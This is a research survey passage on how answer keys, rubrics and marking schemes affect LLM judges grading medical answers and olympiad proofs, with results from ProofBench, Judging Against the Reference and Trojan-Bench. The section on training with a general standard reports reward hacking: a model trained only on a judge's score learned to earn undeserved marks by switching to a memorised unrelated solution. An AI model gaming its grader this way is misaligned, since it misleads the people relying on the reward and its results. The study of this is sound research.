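Many pairs that GPT-4.1 had separated correctly became ties, because the remaining criteria didn't cover the fact that distinguished the two answers. The false answers didn't win more often. With the facts removed from the RubricHub rubric, GPT-4.1's AUROC was 0.662, close to the 0.641 it scored on the same pairs with the generic rubric, which uses the same 12 general criteria for every question.

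Some of this loss probably came from deleting four-fifths of the criteria, which would make ties more common whichever ones were removed. Deleting the same number at random would show how much of the effect was due to the facts. Another result does suggest that the facts mattered. Among criteria that at least one of the two answers met, the fact-checking ones were about twice as likely as the others to be met only by the correct answer.

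In the same data, GPT-4.1 judged that the correct answers met only about 27% of the specific rubrics' fact-checking criteria. RubricHub lists many relevant facts for each question, and a conclusion of one or two sentences omits most of them. This does little harm when comparing two answers to the same question, since both lose marks for the same omissions. But if a response had to meet every criterion to pass, hardly any of the correct answers would have passed. A high paired AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee that a rubric fits in the simple model's sense, where each response gets its own verdict.

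The breakdown by criterion also doesn't explain why the false answer had the higher total in 19% of the pairs, since it contains no cases in which the false answer met a criterion that the correct answer failed. The cause could be penalties for meeting some criteria or an error in the breakdown.

### An author with the source text

The models that wrote RubricHub's criteria could read the rest of the abstract from which the correct answer came, an advantage the other two rubrics did not have. Farrow and colleagues point out that this made MedHallu an unusually favourable test for RubricHub, because the abstract often reveals the answer.

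They measured the advantage with a much simpler method that used no rubric. They gave the abstract and each answer to DeBERTa-v3-large, a small language model trained to decide whether one text supports or contradicts another. An answer's score was the estimated probability that the abstract supported it minus the estimated probability that the abstract contradicted it. On the hard pairs, this method separated correct answers from false ones nearly as well as the RubricHub rubrics did, and its result was within their margin of error. The rubrics therefore helped mostly by carrying information from the abstract to the judge.

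This seriously limits what the comparison can show about the quality of automatically written rubrics. A system without the abstract would have to rely on what its models already knew, and could produce specific criteria that were wrong. RubricHub also differed from OpenRubrics in using the source text, stronger authors and many more criteria, so the comparison can't show that specific wording alone improves a rubric.

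But the argument for answer keys assumes that the key's author knows something the judge doesn't, and this experiment met that condition because the judges never saw the abstracts. All three judges became much better at telling correct answers from false ones on the hard pairs once the rubric contained facts from the abstracts. Even with those facts, the false answer outscored the correct one in 14% to 18% of all pairs, depending on the judge.

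### Short factual answers

The two studies support premise 3 for short factual questions, at least when responses can be checked against a stated fact. Lin's judges were capable, but they graded more leniently and less consistently without the official answer. The weaker judges in the medical study could barely tell true from false with general criteria, but did fairly well when the criteria stated the facts. In both studies, the judge's own ability mattered most when it had no key.

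*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* uses 500 pairs to compare how much a reference answer helps a judge with how much the source knowledge behind it does. The judge's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on good and bad answers, was 0.645 with no extra information, 0.852 with the source knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. With the reference answer, the judge doesn't have to find the relevant facts and draw the conclusion from them. But part of the advantage was mechanical, because the correct answers in the test repeated the reference, and real responses usually word things differently.

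None of these experiments tests premise 5, that a response deserves credit exactly when it matches the key. Lin compared the judges' marks with marks based on the full rubric, so a valid answer that the rubric overlooked would have counted as wrong throughout. In the medical study, the correct answer and the facts in the best rubric came from the same abstract, so a mismatch was unlikely. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* concludes that matching is hard to beat when the reference answers are complete and up to date, conditions that these experiments nearly meet.

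Ordinary medical rubrics are further from an answer key. When Farrow and colleagues inserted single errors into answers to HealthBench questions, more than half of the scores stayed the same, usually because no criterion mentioned the changed fact.

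## Mathematical proofs: solutions, marking schemes and general standards

A medical rubric can state a fact the answer should contain, but a proof question usually states the result already, as in the odd-numbers example. A useful answer key therefore has to show how to prove the result. Some problems ask for a number, but a response can reach the right number by invalid reasoning.

This casts doubt on two premises of the argument for answer keys. Matching may not be much easier than judging unaided (premise 3), because an expected step can appear in unfamiliar notation or inside a longer argument, and the judge has to check that the response proves the step rather than just asserting it. A correct proof may also fail to match the key at all (premise 5). A computer program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but a person or model has to read one written in ordinary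 prose.

### The marking scheme for one problem

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) prints a marking scheme for Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The problem concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For some k smaller than n, every polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root.

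The reference solution supposes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction:

1. It keeps only k + 1 of the roots, so that n = k + 1.
2. P is now a product of n factors. Removing any one factor leaves a polynomial of degree k that divides P, so each of these n polynomials has a zero coefficient. Their first and last coefficients can't be zero, which leaves n − 2 places, so two of the polynomials have a zero in the same place.
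3. Comparing those two shows that the polynomial left after removing both factors has two zero coefficients in a row.
4. A polynomial whose roots are all real and different can't have two zero coefficients in a row. For example, x³ − 1 has two in a row and only one real root.

The scheme gives 1 point for the first step and 2 for each of the others, for a total of 7. It accepts two different proofs of the last step. A response that stops after step 2 can earn at most 3 points, and one with a flawed proof of step 4 can earn at most 5. Naming theorems or working through specific examples earns nothing.

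None of the seven points is for the conclusion. The scheme lists what the judge should look for and how many points an incomplete proof should get. If a response completes the first three steps but asserts the fourth as a well-known fact, it loses the 2 points for that step. Without the scheme, the judge would have to notice for itself that the response had skipped a substantial part of the problem. But if the judge applies the scheme literally, a correct proof that doesn't use step 2 will lose points.

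### ProofBench

To measure how much such schemes help, Ma and colleagues built ProofBench, a dataset of 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a proof for every problem. Experts with experience of national olympiads or the Putnam, a hard undergraduate contest, scored the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. Most of the proofs were poor, and the average score was about 2.4.

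Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from the reference solutions, and the experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality. The experts used each scheme as a guide to the expected route but could give full credit to a valid alternative. For 41% of the proofs, more than one expert gave a score, and these scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

Six models then graded the proofs under four conditions. The table gives their mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's score and the experts' score.

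| Judge | Problem only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

For every judge, the marking scheme reduced the error more than the reference solution did. Ma and colleagues conclude that the choice of judge matters much more than what the judge receives, but R1 is an exception. The scheme cut R1's error by 1.54 points, which is more than the 1.16-point gap between R1 and o3 when both had only the problem. With the scheme, R1's error was 0.23 points higher than o3's.

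Even with the scheme, GPT-4o, the only one of the six judges that doesn't reason at length before answering, still had a much larger error than the rest. Llama 3.1 70B, which Ma and colleagues tested separately, had an error of 3.95 with only the problem and 3.19 with the scheme. Giving every proof a zero would have produced a smaller error, about 2.4, because that was the experts' average score. Matching a proof to a list of steps evidently takes a good deal of mathematical ability, unlike finding a stated fact in a short medical answer.

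These models are all from 2025 or earlier. Current models are far stronger at mathematics, so the sizes of the errors are out of date. The differences between conditions are more likely to hold for proofs near the limit of what a current judge can check.

### Why a full solution did so little for R1

Gemini wrote the marking scheme from the reference solution, so the scheme adds little mathematics. Yet giving R1 the solution reduced its error by only 0.11 points. R1 erred mainly by scoring proofs too high, by an average of 2.58 points when given only the problem, 2.45 with the solution and 0.42 with the scheme.

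A likely explanation is that the solution shows what earns seven points but not how to score an incomplete proof, and most of these proofs were incomplete or wrong. In the first two conditions, the judge had to place each proof on a general scale, where 3 or 4 meant partial progress with significant errors and 5 or 6 meant largely correct with minor issues. A judge that mistakes a fatal error for a minor one will give 5 or 6. With the marking scheme, the judge has to find each step before awarding points for it, so a proof that lacks the central step can't get those points, however convincing the rest sounds.

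Ma and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their ranking results fit it. They measured how well each judge ordered each problem's three proofs, using a rank correlation where 1 means a perfect match with the experts' order. R1 scored 0.10 with only the problem, 0.29 with the solution and 0.45 with the marking scheme. The solution apparently helped R1 tell better proofs from worse ones, even though it still overrated nearly all of them.

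Stronger judges also scored bad proofs too high when they had no solution or marking scheme. When o3 had only the problem, it overrated proofs that the experts had scored 0 to 2 by an average of 1.7 points. On proofs scored 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 points less than with the solution and scheme, so its scores bunched toward the middle. In one case, o3 gave 7 points to a proof of a Putnam problem and described it as essentially correct. With the solution and scheme, it identified a key inequality that fails for some values and gave 1 point. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs whose scores differed most between the two conditions and found that 80% had a sophisticated presentation but contained a fundamental logical error.

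They also found that o3 overrated proofs by 1.4 points on problems where its own proof had earned 2 points or fewer. This fits the earlier evidence that judges do worse on questions they can't answer. But other models also tend to write bad proofs for these problems, and o3 overrated bad proofs in general, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of being unable to solve the problem.

### Strict and flexible instructions

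A judge's instructions must also specify how closely to follow the marking scheme. Ma and colleagues gave three judges the reference solution and the scheme, and varied the instructions for using them. Under the strict instructions, the judge had to award points according to the scheme. Under the flexible instructions, the scheme was advisory, and the judge had to match the steps of a valid alternative proof to equivalent steps in the scheme and award the same points.

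| Judge | Error, strict | Error, flexible | Average overrating, strict | Average overrating, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.10 | 0.96 | −0.30 | −0.01 |
| o4-mini | 1.27 | 1.37 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.23 | 1.34 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

The strongest judge did better with flexible instructions, while the other two did better with strict ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that a strong model can recognise when an unexpected step serves the same purpose as an expected one, and that weaker models with flexible instructions award too many points.

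The last two columns suggest a simpler explanation for part of the result. Flexible instructions raised every judge's scores by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Under strict instructions o3 was too harsh, so the increase corrected it, but o4-mini and Gemini were already too generous, so their errors grew. The flexible instructions also improved all three judges' ranking of proofs of the same problem. So o4-mini and Gemini may have handled alternative proofs reasonably well but been too lenient overall. Separate figures for proofs that took an unexpected route would help settle this, but the published results don't include them.

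In the main experiment, judges that had only the marking scheme received strict instructions, while judges that also had the solution received flexible ones. With the solution added, o3's error fell from 1.07 to 0.96, probably because of the change in instructions. When the instructions were strict in both cases, adding the solution raised o3's error slightly, to 1.10, and the other two judges' errors also rose slightly. These increases are smaller than the margins of error, but the results don't suggest that a judge with a good marking scheme also needs the full solution.

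### Whose marking scheme

The experts and the judges used the same marking schemes, so some of the improvement could have come from learning how the experts divided up the points, as well as from recognising good mathematics. To test this, Ma and colleagues gave o3 the reference solution with a substitute scheme. Its error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 with a new scheme written by Gemini and to 1.20 with one written by o3.

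Both figures are still better than o3's 1.33 with the solution alone. But about half to two-thirds of the scheme's improvement over the solution alone disappeared when the scheme was no longer the experts' own. Two sensible authors can disagree about whether a step is worth one point or three, and, as with the exam question about dams, a judge can't work out which the examiner chose just by being more capable.

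The experts also criticised how the schemes gave partial credit. In a trial on a problem from another American olympiad, the model-written schemes gave points for steps in the official solution. The contest's own scheme gave points for how strong a bound the student proved, regardless of method. A route criterion can therefore specify an intermediate result without requiring a particular way of reaching it. The experts thought a model would struggle to write such criteria without examples, because it can't anticipate the other routes. They also complained that many schemes gave points just for stating a lemma.

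### ProofGrader

The best system in the study, ProofGrader, gives o3 a reference solution, a marking scheme and flexible instructions. o3 grades each proof five times, and the system takes the median. Its error was 0.93, and 78% of its scores were within a point of the experts'.

ProofGrader still scored 10.8% of proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low. Ma and colleagues examined 50 of its worst cases. Some overrated proofs had sections and lemmas that closely resembled the marking scheme, but their central claim was false. Some underrated proofs came from models that had tried a wrong approach, abandoned it and then found a correct one. Human graders mark the final argument in such cases, but ProofGrader penalised the false start. It also sometimes penalised one mistake twice, by withholding the points for a step and then deducting more for the same error.

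Ma and colleagues also tested whether ProofGrader could pick out good proofs. They had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts scored every proof. The proofs that ProofGrader ranked first averaged 4.14 points, while the best proof for each problem averaged 4.62. When o3 only labeled proofs correct or incorrect, the proofs it chose averaged 2.48. Such labels don't distinguish between incorrect proofs, which can differ greatly in quality.

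### One standard for every problem

A developer can instead give the judge the same general standard for every problem, with no list of expected steps. DeepSeekMath-V2, a 685-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to write proofs, is the best-known example. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, print a version of its grading standard that they adapted for their own work:

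- A score of 1 is for a completely correct solution that carries out and clearly demonstrates every step.
- A score of 0.5 is for a generally correct solution with minor errors or some omitted details.
- A score of 0 is for a solution that contains fatal errors or severe omissions, or doesn't address the problem.

Under another rule, a response that relies on a published result must prove that result, not just cite the paper.

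Like other open criteria, this standard favours no particular method of proof. It doesn't require a reference solution, so a judge can use it on unsolved problems, and it can't contain a mistake about a particular problem. But without an answer key, the accuracy of the grading depends entirely on how often the judge is right unaided.

The first column of the ProofBench table gives reason for caution about that dependence, because the judges in that condition applied a general standard with more levels. DeepSeek also did more than give the standard to an ordinary model. According to *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek's training procedure was expensive, needed human judgements at several stages and included "meta-verifiers", models that check the grading model's work. The resulting system scored 61% on the ProofBench problems when Gemini 3 Pro graded its proofs, compared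 with 67% for Gemini 3 Pro itself. So a general standard can be part of a successful training method, but this result doesn't show how well the standard works without the additional checks.

### Training with a general standard

Tan and colleagues used their version of the standard to train small models on 20,000 mathematics problems with final answers. The judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, also had a reference solution, so the experiment doesn't test a general standard without an answer key.

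A program first checked each final answer. Rewarding only the final answer gives a lucky guess as much credit as a careful derivation, and once all the responses to a problem are correct, it gives no reason to prefer one over another. So Tan and colleagues added a second component for the quality of the reasoning:

total advantage = outcome advantage + process advantage

An advantage measures how much better a response scored than other responses to the same problem. It is the response's score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. The outcome advantage compares all the responses, while the process advantage compares only those with a correct final answer and is zero for the rest. Suppose four of eight responses have the right answer, and the judge scores the reasoning 1 in two of them and 0.5 in the other two. The two advantages then add up to about 2 for the well-reasoned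 correct responses, 0 for the poorly reasoned correct ones, and −1 for the incorrect ones.

With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.3% on a set of olympiad problems, compared with 46.3% when the reward depended only on the final answer. Replacing the judge's scores with random ones gave worse results than using the final answer alone, so the judge's scores carried useful information.

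But when the judge's score was the only reward, training collapsed. Accuracy rose to 44.0% over the first 300 steps, and then the responses became much longer. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the judge's average score rose toward the maximum of 1.

The model had learned to get undeserved marks from the judge. On one number theory problem, three responses began sensibly, then switched to the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors and solved that instead. The judge had the reference solution, and the standard assigns zero to a response that doesn't address the problem. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model had memorised a short, tidy solution of the kind that earns full marks.

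The same judge had looked reliable on ordinary responses. On 500 solutions from the untrained model, its scores matched the majority of three human annotators 91.2% of the time. Agreement was 94.6% for solutions with a correct final answer, which implies about 85% for the others. High agreement before training therefore didn't guarantee a safe reward. In the successful version, the program that checked final answers kept the judge's mistakes on wrong answers from affecting training. That check can't be used for problems that ask only for a proof, because they have no final answer.

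Qu and colleagues used the same judge to train QED-Nano, a model with 4 billion parameters, to write olympiad proofs, but gave the judge a marking scheme for each problem. QED-Nano first learned to imitate DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs, and training with the judge then raised its score on the ProofBench problems from 33% to 45%. An experienced evaluator read a sample of the finished model's proofs and found no clear evidence that it was exploiting the automatic grader, though one high-scoring proof contained an algebraic error and too many gaps. The contrast with the collapse in the other experiment favours marking schemes, but the two projects also used different starting models, problems and training settings.

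### Comparing general standards

The wording of a general standard can greatly change a judge's results. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) compared three prompts that ask a judge to mark a proof correct or incorrect without a problem-specific key. They took the majority of five verdicts on each of 204 proofs from 2025 contests. In the table, precision is the share of the proofs the judge passed that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct proofs that it passed.

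| Prompt | Qwen3-30B precision | Qwen3-30B recall | GPT-OSS-120B precision | GPT-OSS-120B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check each step and stop at the first error | 18% | 100% | 42% | 95% |
| Pass a proof that would earn at least 5 points out of 7 | 23% | 100% | 46% | 99% |
| Pass a proof only if it rigorously justifies every step | 58% | 87% | 94% | 45% |

Both judges passed more bad proofs with the first prompt than with the second, even though the first is worded more strictly, with any error enough to fail a proof. The third prompt differs in both standard and procedure. The judge must report every issue, classify each as a critical error or a gap in justification, and not repair anything. The ban on repairs may matter, since a judge that fills a gap in the proof while reasoning can easily credit the response with having filled it.

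No prompt was best for both judges. The strictest prompt more than doubled Qwen3-30B's precision with a modest loss of recall, but it made GPT-OSS-120B reject more than half of the correct proofs.

Mahdavi and colleagues also added a marking scheme to the second prompt and concluded that it didn't improve performance significantly. On the 204 contest proofs, precision barely changed for either judge. But on 429 proofs from ProofBench, the precision of the weaker judge, Qwen3-30B, rose from 39% to 61%, while its recall fell from 91% to 85%. GPT-OSS-120B's precision rose from 74% to 80% with almost no change in recall. ProofBench's experts had used the same schemes, which may partly explain why the schemes helped more there.

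Giving the judge the final answer helped much more. For 19 hard problems with numerical answers, Mahdavi and colleagues assembled equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so passing solutions at random would give a precision of 50%. With the second prompt alone, Qwen3-30B's precision was 60%. Adding the expected answer raised it to 92%. The judge could then compare two numbers, which isn't possible when the question asks for a proof.

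The evidence on choosing the best of several proofs is also mixed. On the same 29 problems that Ma and colleagues used, giving judges a reference proof or marking scheme didn't improve their choices. Only 14 of these problems had a correct proof to choose, and each problem changes the success rate by more than three percentage points, so the set is too small to settle the disagreement.

### Instructions for a judge that has a marking scheme

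Before training QED-Nano, Qu and colleagues compared five grader prompts, two of them adapted from prompts in the table above. All five included a marking scheme, so the comparison tests how to use a scheme, not whether to have one. They used GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and tested it on 438 human-graded solutions to 22 problems.

Their measure suits training, where only differences between responses to the same problem matter. For each grader, they subtracted its average score for the problem from its score for each solution, then compared the results with those from human graders, so a judge that always scores two points too high is not penalised. The error was 1.21 with a strict version of the ProofBench prompt, 1.36 with the prompt that requires rigour at every step, and 1.43 with the flexible ProofBench prompt. The other two prompts had errors of 1.56 and 1.57.

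Since general leniency doesn't affect this measure, the result suggests that stricter instructions can do more for a small judge than make it less lenient. But "strict" is a loose description of the winning prompt. Qu and colleagues say it rejects solutions that deviate from the scheme, yet the version they print still includes an instruction to award points for valid alternative methods, though it omits some of the flexible prompt's warnings against penalising them.

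They then tested whether the judge should also see a reference solution, using Gemini 3 Pro's grades as the standard. Showing the solution slightly increased the error of all three judge configurations, by 0.02 to 0.08 points, which agrees with the ProofBench results under strict instructions. The choice of judge also made little difference, with errors of 1.16 for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.19 for GPT-OSS-20B at the same reasoning effort. However, Gemini 3 Pro had also written the marking schemes, so the test shows that these judges could apply a scheme much as its author would.

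### What a general standard requires of the judge

A judge with only a general standard has to follow the whole argument and notice any false step. High accuracy on a set of graded proofs doesn't prove that a model can do this. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that calls a proof incorrect if the problem contains the word "triangle", and otherwise calls it correct only if the proof contains three dashes in a row. On one widely used test set, this rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It worked because models often fail at geometry and some of the better models separate sections with dashes.

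Training a judge can strengthen such habits. After Mahdavi and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on human-graded proofs, its precision on the 204 contest proofs rose from 23% to 54%. On the problems with numerical answers, its precision hardly changed but its recall fell from 67% to 17%. The researchers suspect that the judge mainly learned to recognise missing justifications and got no better at finding false mathematics.

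The judge also has to decide whether a gap is minor or fatal. In the olympiad problem, the assertion about two zero coefficients in a row is true, and a reader might take it for a standard fact, but the marking scheme gives 2 of the 7 points for proving it. Without the scheme, a judge would have to try to prove the assertion to tell how serious the omission is, so it must be able to solve part of the problem itself.

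This judgement is still needed when every step must be perfect. Suppose a judge assesses each step of a correct proof separately, with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each one. If the errors are independent, a 20-step proof passes only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). When Mahdavi and colleagues tried this method with GPT-OSS-120B on the ProofBench proofs, precision rose from 74% to 89%, but recall fell from 79% to 36%.

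A strict standard can also reject useful work that was not meant to be a full proof. Qu and colleagues had QED-Nano evaluate and revise its own solutions using DeepSeekMath-V2's procedure. This raised its score on one set of proof problems from 40% to 54%, but used 17 times as much computation. On problems that needed only a final answer, its accuracy fell from 66% to 58% because the procedure discarded correct solutions that skipped details.

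Finally, the judge needs a very low rate of false approvals when correct proofs are rare. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs of two difficult olympiad problems, all written by a weaker model and containing critical errors. It passed 7 of them, and neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five judgements eliminated the false approvals. Its verdict was right on the other 41, but a developer who kept only the proofs it approved would have had only incorrect ones.

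## Judges that overrule or misread the key

Premise 4 of the argument for answer keys is that the judge follows the text of the criteria. But a judge can overrule the key when it contradicts what the judge learned in training. It can also misread the key and credit a response that only resembles the correct answer.

### Swapping the reference answer

*Judging Against the Reference* tested whether judges overrule the key by giving them false keys. It took about 3,450 questions from four sets, NQ-Open, PopQA, SciQ (science questions) and FreshQA (which includes facts that change over time), and replaced each true reference answer with a false one in two ways. A random swap uses another answer of the same type from the same set, for example changing the number of University of California campuses from 10 to 126. A plausible swap uses a believable mistake written by GPT-5, such as saying that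 Iceland consists of glaciers instead of volcanoes.

For each question, GPT-4o wrote one response that agreed with the true reference and one that agreed with the false one. Thirteen judges graded both responses against each reference. A judge that follows its key should pass whichever response matches that key. The table gives results, in percent, for five judges on SciQ with random swaps.

| Judge | Follows true key | Follows false key | Passes the response that matches the false key | Passes the true response despite the false key |
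|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 8.2 |

A judge that ignored a false key and relied on its own correct knowledge would score zero in the second column, because it would grade both responses wrongly by the key's standard. A judge that rejected every response would score 50%. GPT-4o came close to rejecting everything, failing about 86% of each kind of response. It mostly passed only responses that agreed with both the key and its own knowledge, and almost no response does when the key is false. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B was more inclined to pass a response that agreed with either one.

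Overruling a false key is therefore less useful than it sounds. GPT-4o withheld credit from responses that repeated the key's error, but it also failed most of the correct responses. In reinforcement learning, a judge that fails everything gives the model being trained nothing to learn from, though that is still better than rewarding the error, as GPT-5's grading would. In the simple model, these false keys have a fit of zero because every response gives either the truth or the key's error, so the judge that follows the key most faithfully is wrong most often.

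Random swaps are also less plausible than the mistakes a competent author would make. With plausible swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o followed the false key 77.1% of the time and GPT-5 98.1%. Judges are thus least likely to catch the kind of error that authors tend to make.

### What makes a judge overrule

Judges overruled the key more often when they had more knowledge that conflicted with it. For questions whose answer is a person, the altered key named one of the 50 most-viewed or 50 least-viewed people in PopQA, measured by Wikipedia traffic. Accuracy fell further with the famous names. A judge has learned a lot about Dwayne Johnson that conflicts with the claim that he played the Elephant Man, but it has learned little about an obscure person that could conflict with the key. Judges also overruled keys more often on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly.

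Larger models didn't consistently follow the key more reliably. For instance, Qwen3-30B lost more accuracy than Qwen3-4B when the key was false. The reasoning versions of both did better, but on SciQ the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B still followed a random false key only 58.3% of the time.

The researchers tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The table shows how many percentage points its accuracy on SciQ fell when a false key replaced the true one.

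| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Tells the judge to use only the key | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Gives examples of grading with swapped keys | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Asks for reasoning before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Asks for reasoning and takes a majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 |

An explicit instruction helped somewhat. Asking for reasoning helped with plausible swaps but made grading worse with random ones. The researchers read 50 cases that GPT-4o graded correctly without reasoning but incorrectly when it had to reason first. In all of them, GPT-4o openly overrode the key in its reasoning. In one, the key named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was wrong, gave Shere Khan as the answer, and failed the response that matched the key.

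Under the standard prompt, the judge decides whether an answer is correct, which may lead it to consult its own knowledge. With a criterion such as "States that Iceland consists of volcanoes", the judge only has to check whether the response contains that statement. Judges might overrule such criteria less often, but the experiment covered only whole reference answers to factual questions.

### True keys that contradict the judge

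A weak judge most needs an answer key on questions it would get wrong, where a correct key contradicts the judge's own answer. If the judge overruled correct keys as readily as GPT-4o overruled incorrect ones, the key would fail on the questions where its author's knowledge was supposed to help.

A judge that is wrong more often than its keys should defer to them. Suppose 5% of the keys are false, and a weak judge is firmly mistaken on 20% of the questions. Suppose it also follows keys it disagrees with 77% of the time instead of 99%, as GPT-4o did with plausible swaps. The extra overruling corrects about 1% of verdicts (22% of the 5% with false keys) and spoils about 4% (22% of the 19% where the key is true but the judge is mistaken).

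*Judging Against the Reference* partially tests whether judges defer to the key. The researchers selected questions on which a judge's own answer disagreed with the true reference, then had the judge grade once with each as the key. On NQ-Open, accuracy was nearly the same in both conditions. They take this as evidence that judges grade reliably when the key agrees with them. It also means that judges did about as well when the true key contradicted them, which is encouraging for weak judges.

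However, the researchers report only the difference between the two conditions, so accuracy with the true references could have been high or low. Some of the disagreements were also slight. For example, one reference gives "separationism" as the word for the separation of church and state, while GPT-4o had answered "secularism". GPT-5 disagreed with 351 of the 1,000 NQ-Open references, and it seems unlikely to have been plainly wrong on all of them.

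The paired test by Krumdick and colleagues gives clearer evidence that judges mostly accept a correct key when their own answer is wrong. On questions the judges couldn't answer, expert references restored most of their agreement with human graders, though the weakest judges still lagged behind.

Judges can also follow a key too closely. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, judges using references were too strict 66 times and too lenient 5 times across 624 answers. Most of the strict errors came from judges following incomplete references.

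For some weak judges, the larger problem was leniency even when they had a true key. On SciQ, Llama 3.1 8B passed 53.5% of the plausible wrong responses, even though the key contradicted them. Size doesn't fully explain this, since the much larger Qwen2.5-72B passed 30.6% and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B only 12.3%. The researchers had kept only wrong answers that every judge rejected when asked about them directly, so the judges weren't passing them simply because they believed them.

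### Quadratic weighted kappa

Proofs give a judge more room to misread a key, because it has to decide whether each step in a long argument counts as the step in the marking scheme. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* measures this with quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK. Cohen's kappa counts every disagreement equally, but QWK penalises large differences in grade much more than small ones:

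QWK = 1 − (sum of w × O) / (sum of w × E)

O is the share of proofs that received each pair of grades, one from the judge and one from the experts. E is the share expected if the same grades were paired at random. On a scale from 0 to 7, the weight w is the squared difference between the two grades divided by 49, so a one-point difference has weight 1/49 and a seven-point difference has weight 1. The 49s cancel, so QWK is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference to the average squared difference expected under random pairing.

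Suppose the experts give four proofs 0, 2, 5 and 7 points.

| Judge's grades | Average squared difference | Under random pairing | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5, 6 | 0.5 | 11.5 | 0.96 |
| 5, 6, 7, 7 | 11.25 | 15.5 | 0.27 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 0 |

The judge in the middle row ranks the proofs in almost the right order, and its ordinary correlation with the experts is 0.95. Its QWK is low because it scores the bad proofs far too high.

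### Planted errors in olympiad proofs

The Trojan-Bench benchmark has 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Its creators started from correct solutions and planted errors, such as logical gaps and misapplied theorems, meant to lose particular points in the marking scheme. Two experts graded every solution independently, agreeing with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.76, and then settled on a consensus grade.

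Judges graded the solutions either with both a reference solution and a marking scheme or with neither. With majority votes over 16 attempts, the added material raised QWK by 0.06 on average, a relative improvement of 24%. The best result was 0.69 with the material and 0.53 without it. The 0.69 is just below 0.70, which some guidelines for automated scoring in education treat as acceptable.

The average hides opposite effects. The table gives averages over individual attempts. Overrating is in points out of 7, and a negative figure means the judge was too harsh.

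| Judge | QWK with key | QWK without | Overrating with key | Overrating without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 0.63 | 0.40 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.42 | 0.46 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 1.9 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.18 | 2.9 | 1.0 |

The last four judges agreed better with the experts when they had no key. For GPT-5-mini, the difference is smaller than the variation between attempts, and in one set of single attempts it agreed better with the experts when it had the key. Its ordinary correlation with the experts was also higher with the key (0.52) than without it (0.46). The key seems to have made GPT-5-mini give higher grades without making it worse at ordering the proofs, as with the judge in the middle row of the example.

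### How a marking scheme can mislead

The paper's main text attributes the lower agreement to judges that couldn't follow the reference solution and produced hallucinated responses. The appendix attributes it more specifically to these judges matching the wording of a proof to the lines of the marking scheme without checking the mathematics.

The experts gave zero to one faulty proof about sharing out cupcakes. The proof uses Hall's theorem, a result about when everyone in a group can be paired with something different, but applies it to a wrongly defined network of people and cupcakes. Without the key, Kimi-K2.5 listed six major problems with the proof and gave it an average of 0.69 points out of 7. With the key, it called the network "a viable reformulation" and gave the proof full marks in every attempt.

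With the key, GPT-5-mini noticed the wrong definition but still gave partial credit for Hall's theorem and a later step, while stating that both depended on the faulty network. It averaged 5.62 with the key and 0.75 without it. Judges in *RealMath-Eval* (2026) made a similar mistake with human students' solutions, sometimes identifying the main error but still scoring the solution too high. That study attributes the failure more to turning errors into marks than to detecting them.

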